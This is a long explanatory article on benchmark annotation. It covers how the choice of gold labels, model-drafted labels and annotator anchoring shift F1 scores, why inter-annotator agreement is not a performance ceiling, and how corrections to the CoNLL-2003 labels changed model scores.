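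Majority vote cannot always settle such cases, because three annotators may mark three different stretches. A project then has to pay someone to adjudicate or keep one annotator's version. *Single versus Multiple Annotation for Named Entity Recognition of Mutations* (Martinez Iraola and Jimeno Yepes, 2021) compared the two options on research abstracts with genetic mutations marked by experts. In 207 of 1,331 sentences, a single expert's labels differed from the version that two experts agreed on after discussion. The single expert marked 1,312 mutations, while the agreed version had 1,543. Even if every span the single expert marked was right, the F1 against the agreed version could not exceed 0.92. Models trained on the single expert's labels also missed mutations. BioBERT, one of these models, had an F1 of 0.679 on the agreed test labels, compared with 0.760 after training on agreed labels,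 and most of the loss was in recall.

### The same output against two sets of gold labels

Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji (2026), in *Same Output, Different Gold*, measured how far a score moves when only the gold labels change. They had the full annotation record of a commercial benchmark for finding personal information, such as names, phone numbers and addresses, in 24,939 customer-service texts in Hindi, Portuguese, Polish, Swedish, Chinese and Arabic. Annotators labelled nearly every text twice, independently. The record doesn't identify individuals, so "annotator A" and "annotator B" are two labelling passes, not necessarily two people. A pipeline turned the passes into the gold labels that shipped with the benchmark, and experts later labelled about a tenth of the texts again from scratch.

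The two annotation passes had an exact-match F1 of 79.6 out of 100 when scored against each other, ranging from 71.7 in Arabic to 87.8 in Chinese. When annotators in both passes marked the same stretch of text, they gave it the same type 96.7% of the time. Kulshreshtha and colleagues conclude that the annotators disagreed mostly about boundaries, such as whether "Dr." is part of a name or a country code is part of a phone number. That is plausible, but their scoring treats a shifted boundary and an overlooked item alike, so they cannot tell how much each contributed to the disagreement.

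A third pass was supposed to settle disagreements between annotators A and B, but it skipped some of them. In those cases the pipeline kept A's version 98.7% of the time, a default that no released description of the benchmark mentions. This default decided the labels of 10.6% of all texts and 16.5% of the Arabic ones. When the third pass did handle a disagreement, the result matched B slightly more often than A (42.3% against 38.5%), so the overall preference for A came from the default.

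To see how this affected scores, the researchers treated the two annotators' labels as the outputs of two systems. They scored each against the shipped gold labels and against the experts' labels, on the 2,628 texts that had both.

| | F1 against shipped gold | F1 against expert gold | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | 91.62 | 86.67 | 4.95 (3.23 to 6.27) |
| Annotator B | 88.79 | 86.79 | 2.00 (0.26 to 3.37) |
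| A's lead over B | 2.83 | −0.12 | 2.95 (1.97 to 3.87) |

A scores clearly higher than B against the shipped labels, but the two are level against the experts' labels. The shipped labels were identical to A's on 83.4% of these texts and to B's on 76.1%, and an annotator cannot lose points on a text where the gold labels copy their own. Both therefore gain from the shipped labels, and A gains more. The experts' labels matched each annotator's on 70.5% of texts. The experts have their own conventions, but their labels give a fairer comparison here because they were not built from either annotator's output.

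The most striking result was in Hindi, where A led B by 3.97 points against the shipped labels but trailed by 1.30 against the experts' labels, a change of 5.27 points (2.64 to 8.05). The 1.30-point deficit could be due to chance, so Kulshreshtha and colleagues do not claim that B is the better annotator. They claim only that the choice of gold labels changed the comparison, which they tested directly. Finding that one lead was statistically significant and the other was not would not have been enough to show this.

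Results in the other languages varied. In Portuguese, A's lead shrank from 4.59 points to 0.18, the only other change within a single language to survive correction for the number of tests. In Polish, B was ahead on both sets of labels. In Swedish, A's score hardly moved (0.78 points, with an interval from −7.42 to 6.58), and the researchers note that the Swedish experts' labels also happen to favour A. They removed 11 duplicated items in which the experts' labels exactly copied one annotator's, because one way of handling the duplicates was enough by itself to flip the Chinese ranking.

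The released labels also hide disagreement because the pipeline merged 25 types of personal information into 17 before release. One merged class combines national identity numbers, tax identifiers and account numbers, two of which annotators had often confused. After the merge, the annotators appear to agree on those two types, and confusing them does not lower a model's score.

### The reference-sensitivity band

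Kulshreshtha and colleagues propose that benchmarks publish a "reference-sensitivity band" next to the F1 score to show how much the choice of gold labels alone can change the score. The band requires no new annotation if the organisers have kept the individual labels and have two defensible versions of the gold labels. Kulshreshtha and colleagues calculate it as follows.

1. Score the same outputs against both versions and record how far each output's F1 moves.
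2. Resample the items with replacement a few thousand times, repeating the calculation each time, to get a 95% interval for each change. The items to resample are whole texts, because spans in the same text are not independent.
3. Take the largest change and report the upper end of its interval.

The largest overall change in this benchmark is A's, at 4.95 points. The upper end of its interval is 6.27, so the band is 6.3 points. Using B's change instead gives a band of 3.4. Against the shipped labels, the gaps between A and B range from 1.46 points in Polish to 4.59 in Portuguese. All of them are smaller than 6.3, and three are larger than 3.4.

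The band measures how far one system's score can move. It is not a significance threshold for comparing two systems, because a change of gold labels often moves both scores in the same direction. Here A fell by 4.95 points and B by 2.00, so the gap between them changed by only 2.95. To judge whether one system beats another, a reader needs the change in the gap, which the researchers also recommend publishing. The band is wider than a typical change would make it, because they picked the largest change after seeing all the results.

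A more serious problem is that part of the band comes from scoring annotators against copies of their own work. To avoid this, the researchers repeated the analysis on only the texts where the shipped gold copied neither annotator. A's lead disappeared (−0.09 points), and so did the change in the lead (0.10). But only 135 texts were left, and the intervals run from about −4.5 to 4.5 for the lead and from −2.8 to 2.9 for the change, so the check cannot show whether the effect would remain under a neutral rule.

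The outputs also came from humans, and nobody has run the same test on models with this data. The effect may be smaller for a model that played no part in the labelling, since it cannot gain from literal copying. A model trained on labels from the same pipeline could still learn A's conventions and get credit for them, as happened with DocRED's omissions. Two annotators who follow the same guidelines are probably also more alike than two models from different companies.

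The researchers' simplest recommendation is to count how often the gold labels exactly match each annotator's. This takes a couple of lines of code, and a consistent skew shows that the aggregation rule favours some annotators over others. Annotators can also skew the labels themselves. In simulations reported in *STABLEVAL* (2026), majority vote became less accurate when some annotators were systematically strict and others lenient, while a rule that estimates each annotator's reliability held up better.

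### Gold labels that began as model output

A model can get the same advantage as annotator A if annotators start from its output and correct it. In the main part of their experiment, Schroeder and colleagues showed some crowdworkers GPT-4's suggested themes for each quote, which they could accept or reject. The gold label was again a majority of five. GPT-4's F1, averaged over 20 themes, was 0.47 against labels from people who worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who saw its suggestions. The same comparison gave 0.44 and 0.79 for Llama 3.1 70B, an open model.

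The task is subjective, so a score of 0.47 does not mean that GPT-4 was wrong about half the time. But its output was the same in both comparisons, and the whole difference in score comes from people moving towards it. The suggestions also changed what one would conclude about the speakers from the labels. People working alone found four quotes in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, while people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions found 19. Annotators with suggestions also took longer on average, perhaps partly because they had to answer an extra question about them.

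More experienced annotators and newer models do not remove the effect. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which a system reads a paper about a dataset and fills in 30 fields describing it, such as its licence, creators and known biases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first filled in every field, then 22 volunteers with machine learning experience checked its answers for 102 papers. At least three people checked each answer, and a majority vote decided. They judged the model's answer fully correct in 83.4% of ratings.

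Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.861 against the resulting gold labels, and the next best system scored 0.709. These scores are averages over the fields, not F1 scores. Simple matching rules score the short fields, and an AI judge scores the long ones. Arda and colleagues list Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a rank because it wrote the first draft of the gold labels. To test how much of its lead came from writing that draft, they had GPT-5.4 fill in the fields for ten of the papers and had annotators check its answers under the same procedure. They then scored every system against both sets of gold labels for those papers.

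| System | Gold started from Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gold started from GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.824 | 0.634 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.673 | 0.930 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.695 | 0.681 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.708 | 0.645 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.608 | 0.678 |

Each of the two models that wrote a first draft of the gold labels leads by a wide margin on the labels made from its own draft and loses that lead on the other's. The effect partly extends to related models, as GPT-5.4 Mini gained and Claude Opus 4.7 lost when GPT-5.4 supplied the draft. Among all models except the two that wrote drafts, scores moved by 0.026 on average between the two sets of labels, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.90. The benchmark therefore seems usable for comparing systems that had no part in making it, although comparisons between model families need some caution and ten papers is a small sample.

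The same test is possible for any benchmark whose labels began as model output. The organisers take a sample of items, have a model from a different family write the first draft, keep the rest of the procedure the same, and rescore every system. But if both drafting models tend to make the same choices, those choices will appear in both sets of gold labels, and comparing the sets will not reveal them. Detecting them takes a third set that people label from scratch.

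*Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) used 360 sentences by learners of English and two parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence. For each sentence, one trained student corrected the output of the Turbo parser, another corrected the output of the RBG parser, and a third corrected an analysis that a fourth student had written from scratch. A parser's score is the percentage of words that it connects to the right word with the right relation.

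| Gold labels | Turbo parser | RBG parser |
|---|---|---|
| Written from scratch | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Corrected from Turbo's output | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| Corrected from RBG's output | 84.4 | 87.9 |

The parsers tie on the human labels, but each beats the other on the labels that started from its own output. Each also scores two to three points higher on the other's labels than on the human ones, a shared gain that comparing only the two parser-based sets of labels would miss. Where the versions differed, a fifth student who did not know their origin preferred the human one in 57% to 64% of cases, depending on the comparison, so the higher scores were not a sign of better labels.

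Arda and colleagues had no set of answers written from scratch, but they looked separately at the 12% of answers that annotators had replaced with their own. The systems ranked almost the same on those answers as on the full benchmark (a correlation of 0.88). This supports the ranking, but the scores could still be too high for every model that tends to answer as the drafting model did.

Annotators can also see a model's output only after giving their own labels, as they did in *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual project that labels what a remark reveals about its speaker. An expert then reviewed the cases where the model and the annotators differed. The model's answers still included labels that the annotators had missed. For example, the annotators had not labelled an Italian remark that something doesn't look vegetarian as a sign that the speaker is vegetarian.

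## Does agreement between annotators cap the F1 a model can reach?

Researchers often treat the level of agreement between annotators as the highest score a model could get. They reason that if two people give the same label only 82% of the time, nobody should expect a model to match either of them more often than that. Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, quote six papers that make this assumption, one of which states that agreement figures "should be seen as upper bounds on the accuracy of any classifier". None of the six gave a source for the claim, and neither Boguslav and Cohen nor a professional literature-search service could find one.

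Agreement between annotators does not cap the score a model can reach. A model can score above human agreement if it makes fewer mistakes than the annotators do, and sometimes even if it makes more. Assuming otherwise affects how people spend money. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) gives the example of SimLex-999, a test of word similarity. Its creators collected new human judgments because models had already reached the agreement level on older tests, and they concluded that those tests could no longer guide improvement.

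### Measuring agreement as F1

A fair comparison measures the model and the annotators on the same scale. One way is to score the annotators against each other with F1, as Kulshreshtha and colleagues did. Suppose both annotators mark *a* items as positive, only the first marks *b* others, only the second marks *c* others, and neither marks the remaining *d*. Their F1 is then 2a / (2a + b + c), whichever annotator's labels serve as the gold labels.

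In *Agreement, the F-Measure, and Reliability in Information Retrieval* (2005), Hripcsak and Rothschild showed that the average F1 over all pairs of annotators equals their average "positive specific agreement". For two annotators, this is the chance that a positive label picked at random from their combined labels was also given by the other annotator. If both annotators label a items positive, only the first labels b items positive, and only the second labels c, they give 2a + b + c positive labels in total. Of those, 2a match, so the chance is 2a / (2a + b + c).

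They also showed how this relates to Cohen's kappa, which for the same four counts is

κ = 2(ad − bc) / ((a + c)(c + d) + (b + d)(a + b))

As the number of shared negatives d grows, the terms that contain it dominate the formula for kappa. The formula approaches 2ad / (d(2a + b + c)), and d cancels to leave F1. Evans (2025), in *F-measure*, demonstrates this with a = 227, b = 31 and c = 50, which give an F1 of 0.849 for any value of d. Kappa is 0.675 when d is 192, and by the same formula it rises to 0.829 when d is 2,000 and 0.847 when d is 20,000.

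In span tasks, the negatives are all the stretches of text that nobody marked. There are very many of them, and they are not well defined, because nobody can say how many words a "non-entity" should contain, according to *IAA Measures for Classification Tasks* in the manual for the text-processing toolkit GATE. Span projects therefore usually report agreement as F1 rather than kappa. Projects that count tokens can calculate both, and the two come out nearly the same. In *Konooz* (2025), a named entity corpus, kappa and F1 for organisations are both 0.987.

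Comparing a model's F1 with the annotators' kappa is misleading for tasks with few negatives. In Evans's example with 192 shared negatives, a model with an F1 of 0.75 would seem to beat the annotators' kappa of 0.675, although the F1 between the annotators is 0.849.

### Why a model can score higher than the annotators agree

Suppose two annotators label items from two equally common classes. Each is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They agree on 82% of items, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%, and their F1 is also 0.82. A perfect model differs from one of these annotators only where that annotator is wrong, so it scores 0.90 against that annotator's labels. If the gold label is the majority vote of three such annotators, it is right 97.2% of the time (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1), and the perfect model scores 0.972.

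The next table extends this to models that make independent mistakes of their own.

| How often the model is right | F1 against one annotator | F1 against a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 84% | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 90% (same as an annotator) | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| 95% | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.97 |

When a model is scored against one annotator, it passes 0.82 once it is right more often than a second annotator would be. When it is scored against the majority vote of three annotators, it reaches 0.82 by being right only 84% of the time, which is less often than each annotator is. This happens because the vote removes many of the annotators' individual mistakes, while agreement between two people is lowered by the mistakes of both. A model's F1 against a majority of three should therefore be compared with 0.88, the score a fourth annotator would get.

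A model can agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other, even when there is no correct label. If 70% of annotators would call a post abusive and 30% would not, two random annotators agree 58% of the time (0.49 + 0.09). A model that always labels the post abusive agrees with a random annotator 70% of the time, because it never gives the minority label.

Richie and colleagues simulated two annotators labelling items that each had a single numerical feature. The probability that an annotator labelled an item positive rose with the feature. Each annotator labelled half of the 1,000 training items and all 100 test items. A logistic regression trained on the combined labels had an average F1 of 0.67 against the annotators, while the annotators had an F1 of 0.58 against each other. The corresponding kappas were about 0.35 and 0.16.

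Richie and colleagues then made the simulation more realistic. In some runs one annotator was more lenient than the other, which widened the model's lead because the model learned a threshold between the two. Making the annotators more consistent raised their agreement to levels common in practice, and the model could still beat them. They also let the annotators use a second feature that was not available to the model, and in half of the settings the model chose its labels at random according to its estimated probabilities.

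The model's average F1 was higher than the annotators' in 46 of the 54 combinations. In all eight exceptions, the annotators used the hidden feature, and in seven the model also chose at random. In the eighth, the model chose consistently, but the annotators were highly consistent, equally lenient and relied heavily on the hidden feature. So a model scores lower than the annotators when they share information that is unavailable to it and apply that information in the same way.

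Real models often score lower against a human annotator than human annotators score against each other. In *Universal NER v2*, Blevins, Mayhew and colleagues (2026) gave three language models the guidelines that volunteers had used to label names in many languages. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4, had an average F1 of 0.497 against a human annotator, compared with 0.741 between humans. These were 2025 models, two of them small and cheap, and the researchers deliberately did not tune the prompts, so the results don't show the best that current models can do.

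Boguslav and Cohen found 20 systems in six papers that scored above the annotators' agreement, typically by about 0.08. Some of the systems recognised entities in clinical notes. Others detected lies in courtroom testimony, where the score to beat was low because people detect lies only slightly better than chance. Boguslav and Cohen were looking for such systems, so their count shows that these systems exist but not how common they are.

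### Agreement as a ceiling in recent work

Some researchers still treat annotator agreement as a limit on model performance. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairwise comparisons, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. The researchers call this figure a "practical upper bound" for models trained on the labels. Their model was 65.7% accurate, and they conclude that most of its remaining error comes from ambiguous cases.

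That conclusion doesn't follow. For a choice between two options, the best possible model gives the answer that most experts would give. Its accuracy equals the experts' agreement only if every case is either unanimous or evenly split. If all cases are equally contentious, 71.4% agreement means that about 83% of experts take the same side each time. A model that always chose that side would match one expert 83% of the time, and a majority of three 92% of the time. If the gold label is a majority vote, the ceiling could therefore be anywhere from 71% to 92%, which is 6 to 26 points above the model's score.

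The opposite mistake is to claim superhuman skill because a model agrees with a group's combined rating more than the group's members agree with each other. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people and an AI judge scored 168 images. The judge's agreement with the majority was 0.729 (a weighted kappa), against an average of 0.531 between pairs of people. Its agreement with each person separately was between 0.532 and 0.581, so it was about as good as another human rater, and most of its apparent lead came from comparing it with the majority. *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026), which rates scientific figures, likewise warns that its two agreement rates are different quantities. Its best system was within one point of the average human rating 93.4% of the time, while two raters were within one point of each other 71.5% of the time.

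*Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), a study of spoken language tests, shows that one dataset can give several different figures for human agreement. Eighty trained raters scored the same speakers. The average correlation between two raters was 0.39. The average correlation between one rater and the mean of all 80 was at most 0.62, and the median rater's was 0.73. The mean of 80 raters has so little noise that a perfect scorer's correlation with it could reach about 0.99. A scorer at 0.80 would therefore beat a typical rater and still have plenty of room to improve.

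A model that beats human agreement in a like-for-like comparison may still not be more accurate than the humans. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), the average kappa between human annotators was 0.801, and several models had slightly higher agreement with the humans, up to 0.813. The researchers suggest that the models may be filtering out human slips, or that they may be following the majority and missing legitimate minority views. Both explanations fit the same agreement figures, so choosing between them requires looking at the items themselves.

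### What does limit measured F1

Noise in the gold labels sets the limit. In the earlier example, a model can score above 0.90 against a single annotator only by repeating some of that annotator's mistakes. When classes are unequal in size or errors are one-sided, the formulas for label error give the corresponding limit.

If annotators disagree for good reasons, a model's accuracy against a randomly chosen annotator is limited to the average share of people who would choose each text's most popular label. That share is hard to estimate from a few votes per text. If one annotator in five would dissent on a text, three annotators will still be unanimous about half the time, making the text look clear-cut.

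Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, tried to estimate this limit for GoEmotions, which has about 3.4 annotators per text. With the emotions grouped into seven classes, a standard classifier disagreed with a randomly chosen annotator on 38.8% of texts. Between 38% and 103% of that error was unavoidable, depending on how Inoshita corrected for the small number of votes and for careless votes. Unavoidable error cannot exceed total error, so some of the estimates must be too high. Inoshita considers it safe to claim only that at least about a third of the error is unavoidable. These figures are for error rates, and F1 has no equally simple limit because it is not an average over items.

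Foley (2018), in *Explainable Agreement through Simulation for Tasks with Subjective Labels*, argued for a weaker version of the ceiling claim, that a dataset's disagreement limits which improvements researchers should believe. On 343 web pages rated for controversy, Foley simulated a human by drawing one of each page's labels at random and scoring it against the average of the labels. The median AUC over 10,000 runs was 0.890. The best published model had 0.856, and Foley concluded that the dataset was exhausted, because a model that did better than a simulated human might only be learning noise. But the table above shows that a model can beat a human without learning any noise. Suspicion is justified once a score passes what a perfect model would get, which can be higher than the simulated human's score.

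### What agreement still predicts

Low agreement often goes with low scores. Across all the systems that Boguslav and Cohen collected, including those that fell short of human agreement, the rank correlation between agreement and performance was 0.51. It was 0.81 among the 20 systems that beat the annotators, but selecting systems that score above the agreement figure creates some correlation by itself. Richie and colleagues found a correlation of 0.48 in their first simulation, even though the model usually beat the annotators. An annotator who happens to choose the more likely label more often agrees more with both the other annotator and the model.

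This makes agreement useful for finding the hard parts of a task. In Universal NER, annotators agreed well on people's names but less on organisations and places, partly because names like "the White House" can be either. On the Korean test data, the F1 between annotators was 0.945 for people and 0.443 for organisations. The models that Blevins and colleagues trained on the data also did worst on organisations.

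In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), all doctoral students, labelled texts for 14 political science tasks and had 13 language models label the same texts from the same instructions. The recent models agreed with the students about as much as the students agreed with each other, and the models disagreed most on the texts that divided the students. Clarifying a vague set of instructions raised agreement among the students and between students and models, which suggests that part of the apparent limit came from the instructions.

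Models do not always do worse where annotators agree less. In *Automatic Extraction of Structured Information from Brain MRI Reports* (2026), a model did no worse on variables with low human agreement than on those with high agreement.

### When annotators agree on the wrong label

Annotators can agree because they make the same mistakes. Suppose 100 posts are abusive, but 20 use coded insults that the guidelines don't mention. Two careful annotators both miss those 20 and make no other mistakes, so their F1 against each other is 1.00. A perfect model flags all 100 posts. Scored against the annotators' labels, it gets 20 false positives and an F1 of 0.89, well below their agreement. A model that has learned to ignore coded insults but makes no other mistakes scores 1.00.

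Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, simulated a milder version, in which annotators' mistakes follow a pattern. They created 3,000 items with known correct labels, corrupted the labels to different degrees, trained a neural network on 2,000 of the items and tested it on the other 1,000. With random errors, which the network could not learn, its true accuracy exceeded its measured accuracy. When the simulated annotators instead overused one of the five labels, the network learned to overuse it too, and at lower levels of agreement its measured accuracy exceeded its true accuracy.

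The kappa at which this inflation began depended on how well the features predicted the correct labels. When the relationship was very strong, inflation appeared only below a kappa of about 0.55. When it was moderate or strong, inflation appeared at values between 0.67 and 0.8, which many researchers consider tolerable. When it was weak, inflation could appear even above 0.8, so a kappa of 0.8 does not rule out an inflated score.

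Reidsma and Carletta suggest taking the items on which two annotators disagree and testing whether one annotator's labels predict the other's. If they do, the disagreement has a pattern that a model could learn. The test can miss patterns when few items have two labels, and it cannot detect a mistake that both annotators always make, because they agree on those items. To find such mistakes, someone has to check the agreed labels against the guidelines, or the guidelines against the purpose of the task.

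## What happened to F1 scores when the CoNLL-2003 labels were corrected?

Researchers have corrected the labels of CoNLL-2003 more often than those of any other name-recognition benchmark, and some corrections raised F1 scores while others lowered them. The English part consists of Reuters news stories from 1996 with 35,089 labelled names, 5,648 of them in the test set. Each name is labelled as a person, place, organisation or "miscellaneous". The best F1 score rose from 88.8 out of 100 in the 2003 competition to about 93.4 by 2020. In *Identifying Incorrect Labels in the CoNLL-2003 Corpus*, Reiss, Xu and colleagues (2020) estimated that this gain amounts to about 300 fewer mistakes on the test set, where they also found 421 wrong labels.

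Some of the errors are obvious. In a story about British bookmakers, the gold labels mark "William Hill", a betting company, as a person. In a list of results, they mark Florence Masnada's first name as a place, and elsewhere they mark "Wednesday" as an organisation. Other errors come from the software that split the text into sentences. It cut the headline "Results of National Basketball Association games on Friday" after "Basketball", so no label can cover the association's full name.

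### Four corrections, 2019 to 2024

*Named Entity Recognition – Is there a glass ceiling?* (Stanislawek, Wróblewska et al., 2019) produced the first count of gold errors while sorting the mistakes of the best models of the time. The gold label was wrong in 99 of those mistakes.

*CrossWeigh* (Wang, Shang and colleagues, 2019) had five annotators, trained on the original guidelines, recheck the whole test set. Two annotators read each sentence and were encouraged to look up unfamiliar names. They corrected 186 of the 3,453 sentences, or 5.38%, but left odd labels alone if the corpus used them consistently. For example, in lines that announce a game, such as "MINNESOTA AT MILWAUKEE", the gold labels mark the visiting team as an organisation and the home team as a place in all but one of more than 100 cases. Six models trained on the uncorrected data all scored 0.8 to 1.2 points higher on the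 corrected test labels than on the original ones.

Wang and colleagues also developed an automatic check called CrossWeigh. It divides the sentences into ten parts and, for each part, trains a model on sentences from the other nine that contain none of the names in that part. The training data therefore doesn't show how the corpus labelled those names, so the model has to predict their labels from context. CrossWeigh flags a sentence if the prediction differs from the gold label. On the test set, it flagged 573 sentences, including 144 of the 186 that the annotators had corrected.

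Reiss and colleagues were originally looking for names that were too hard for 2003 technology, so they collected names that all 16 competition entries had missed. About a third of the ones they examined turned out to be label errors. This showed them that weak models are useful for finding errors, because a model that fits the corpus very well also reproduces its mistakes. When several weaker models agree with each other but not with the gold label, the label is worth checking again.

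They then trained 17 simple classifiers on compressed output from the language model BERT, deliberately keeping their F1 scores in the range of the 2003 entries. They repeated the training on ten splits of the corpus so that they could check each label with models that had not trained on it. Reviewers read the flagged labels in order of how strongly the models agreed, and stopped when fewer than one in five was wrong. Of 3,182 flagged labels, 850 were wrong, and the reviewers noticed 470 more errors nearby, for a total of 1,320. They found over a third of the errors only because a flagged label was nearby, so the corpus probably still contained many others.

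When Reiss and colleagues corrected the test labels, F1 fell for all 16 competition entries and for three recent models. The best score dropped from 93.2 to 92.6 (the paper's text gives 92.7). In their results, the recent models and the top four entries from 2003 kept their order, but a few lower entries swapped places, and the eighth-placed entry dropped to tenth. The paper nevertheless reports that the ranking did not change.

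*CLEANCONLL* (Rücker and Akbik, 2023) started from the Reiss version and added outside evidence. An earlier project had linked 79% of the names to Wikipedia pages, and the database Wikidata records what kind of thing each page describes. The link for "William Hill" leads to a company, for example, so the name must be an organisation. Simple rules like this determined the type of 4,163 of the 5,595 linked pages, and two people decided the rest.

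They then ran three rounds of cross-checking with Wang and colleagues' method. The first round checked boundaries and types together and led to 521 corrections. The second checked only types and led to 98 more, and the third checked only boundaries and changed 450 sentences. In total they changed 7.0% of the original labels, and 9.4% of those in the test set.

Some of these changes came from new labelling rules rather than from correcting errors. Under the original guidelines, a country's name is a place even when it stands for the national team, as in "Japan began the defence of their Asian Cup title". Rücker and Akbik labelled a name used this way as an organisation, because the corpus already treats clubs that way. They also chose a single type for airports, hospitals and universities, which the corpus had labelled inconsistently. They tried giving adjectives such as "Italian" the type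 of whatever they referred to, but went back to the original label, "miscellaneous". Keeping that change would have raised the share of changed labels to 14.9%.

Rueda, Álvarez Mellado and Lignos (2024), in *CoNLL#*, corrected only the test set and kept to the original guidelines. They compared Wang and colleagues' version with another correction, ReCoNLL, and sided with Wang and colleagues on 69% of the 276 words where the two differed. They also found that the software had split the headline somewhere between its 16th and 20th character in 43 of the 59 reports made up of sports results, a systematic fault that earlier teams had only partly fixed. In total, they changed the labels of 457 words. Three leading models, all trained on the uncorrected data, scored 2.3 to 2.7 F1 points higher on the corrected test set. The best, LUKE, rose from 94.4 to 97.1, and the models' ranking did not change.

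### Why some corrections raised scores and another lowered them

Three of the teams scored models that had trained on the original labels against corrected test labels.

| Correction of the test labels | Conventions | Change in F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | kept | +0.8 to +1.2 (six models) |
| Reiss and colleagues | partly changed | −0.1 to −0.7 (three recent models) |
| Rueda and colleagues | kept | +2.3 to +2.7 (three models) |

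This is probably because the models had learned the old conventions from their training data. Rueda and colleagues note that the Reiss version changed the guidelines as well as fixing errors. For example, it relabelled the home team in "CALGARY AT BOSTON" from place to organisation. A model trained on the original labels has seen many such lines and will call Boston a place. Under the new labels, that answer counts as both a false positive and a false negative. The test set has 41 such lines, about 0.7% of its labels, so a model that had learned the old rule perfectly would lose about 0.7 points on them alone. The model that fell from 93.2 to 92.6 lost 0.66 points overall.

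Reiss and colleagues trained the three recent models on each version of the labels and evaluated every trained model on both. This allows a more direct test of whether conventions matter, because if they do, a model should do best on the test labels that match its training labels.

| | Trained on original, tested on original | Trained on original, tested on corrected | Trained on corrected, tested on original | Trained on corrected, tested on corrected |
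|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flair | 91.7 | 91.4 | 91.0 | 92.3 |
| Pooled Flair | 93.2 | 92.6 | 92.6 | 94.0 |
| BERT | 91.7 | 91.6 | 92.7 | 92.6 |

Flair and Pooled Flair, two models that build on character-level language models, fit the explanation. Both score higher on the test set whose labels match the version they trained on, and training on the corrected data lowers their scores on the original test set. BERT doesn't fit, because its scores on the two test sets are nearly the same whichever labels it trained on, and training on the corrected data raised its score on the original test set by about a point. Reiss and colleagues give one figure for each setting, so it is hard to say how much of this is chance variation between training runs. They suggest another factor, that the errors in the original test set did not follow the patterns of the training set. Such random errors would give no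 advantage to a model trained on the original labels.

A system that reproduced the CLEANCONLL test labels exactly would score only about 91 or 92 against the original ones, by a rough calculation, because 9.4% of them differ. FLERT, a model that Rücker and Akbik trained on the original labels, scores 93.9 on the original test. To score that high, it must have learned to repeat some of the labels that they later changed, whether those were errors or just older conventions.

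Wang and colleagues traced one of Flair's mistakes to a training sentence with football results, which labels only "Tel Aviv" in the club name "Maccabi Tel Aviv". After training on it, Flair made the same mistake on a similar line in the test set in all five runs. When the researchers gave suspicious training sentences less weight, Flair marked the full name in all five runs.

Learned conventions are not the whole explanation, because the Reiss labels were also inconsistent. Rücker and Akbik found that they make the home team an organisation in "CALGARY AT BOSTON" but leave it a place in "LA CLIPPERS AT NEW YORK". They also treat Australia's national team as a place in one story and as an organisation in another. No model can learn a rule that the labels follow only some of the time. This shows in the next table, where Rücker and Akbik trained and tested four models on each version. (Wang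 and colleagues corrected only the test set, so the models in that column trained on the original labels.)

| | Original | Wang and colleagues | Reiss and colleagues | CLEANCONLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flair | 92.8 | 93.8 | 92.9 | 94.2 |
| FLERT | 93.9 | 95.3 | 94.3 | 97.0 |
| Biaffine | 93.8 | 95.0 | 94.3 | 97.1 |
| ACE | 93.6 | 94.8 | 93.5 | 95.9 |

Even with matching training data, the Reiss labels hardly raised F1 scores, and ACE scored slightly lower on them than on the original labels. On CLEANCONLL, FLERT and Biaffine reach about 97, a rise of about three points that reflects fewer errors, more consistent labels, and training and test sets that follow the same conventions. Rueda and colleagues' results suggest that most of this rise comes from the test labels. When they changed only the test labels, the score of FLERT trained on the original data rose from 93.6 to 96.0.

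Flair, the older model, scores 1.2 points below FLERT on the original labels and 2.8 points below it on CLEANCONLL, so the errors had also made the gap between them look smaller. The top model changed from FLERT to Biaffine, but the two are only 0.1 points apart on both versions.

### How many of the models' errors were the gold labels' fault?

Rücker and Akbik trained FLERT on each version of the corpus and took 100 of its errors on each. Two annotators decided whether the model was wrong, the gold label was wrong, or both answers were acceptable. On the original corpus, 47% of the supposed errors were correct answers and the gold label was wrong, compared with 31% on the Reiss version and 6% on CLEANCONLL.

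The main weakness is that the annotators were judging their own work, since they overlapped with the team that had relabelled the corpus, written its conventions and published the paper. Rücker and Akbik acknowledge that this is not ideal. Someone who has decided that a national team is an organisation will see the old label as an error and the new one as correct, although under the original guidelines the old label would be correct and the new one an error.

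Two features of the method also make a low figure more likely. During the relabelling, annotators could see which suggestion came from the gold label and which from a model, and they mostly looked at labels that a model had disputed. In the first round of cross-checking, the model was of the same type as FLERT. Annotators were therefore unlikely to find errors that the model and the gold labels shared. The sample of 100 errors can't include them either, because an answer that matches a wrong gold label does not count as an error.

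A separate team's figures roughly support the 47%. When Rueda and colleagues corrected the test set under the original guidelines, the gap between FLERT's F1 score and a perfect score shrank from 6.4 points to 4.0, or by 37%. The gap shrank by 43% and 48% for the other two models. On net, between a third and a half of the models' apparent errors disappeared without any change to the labeling conventions. These corrections also had limits, since a single graduate student made the final decisions and the team had noticed some of the gold errors by reading the models' output.

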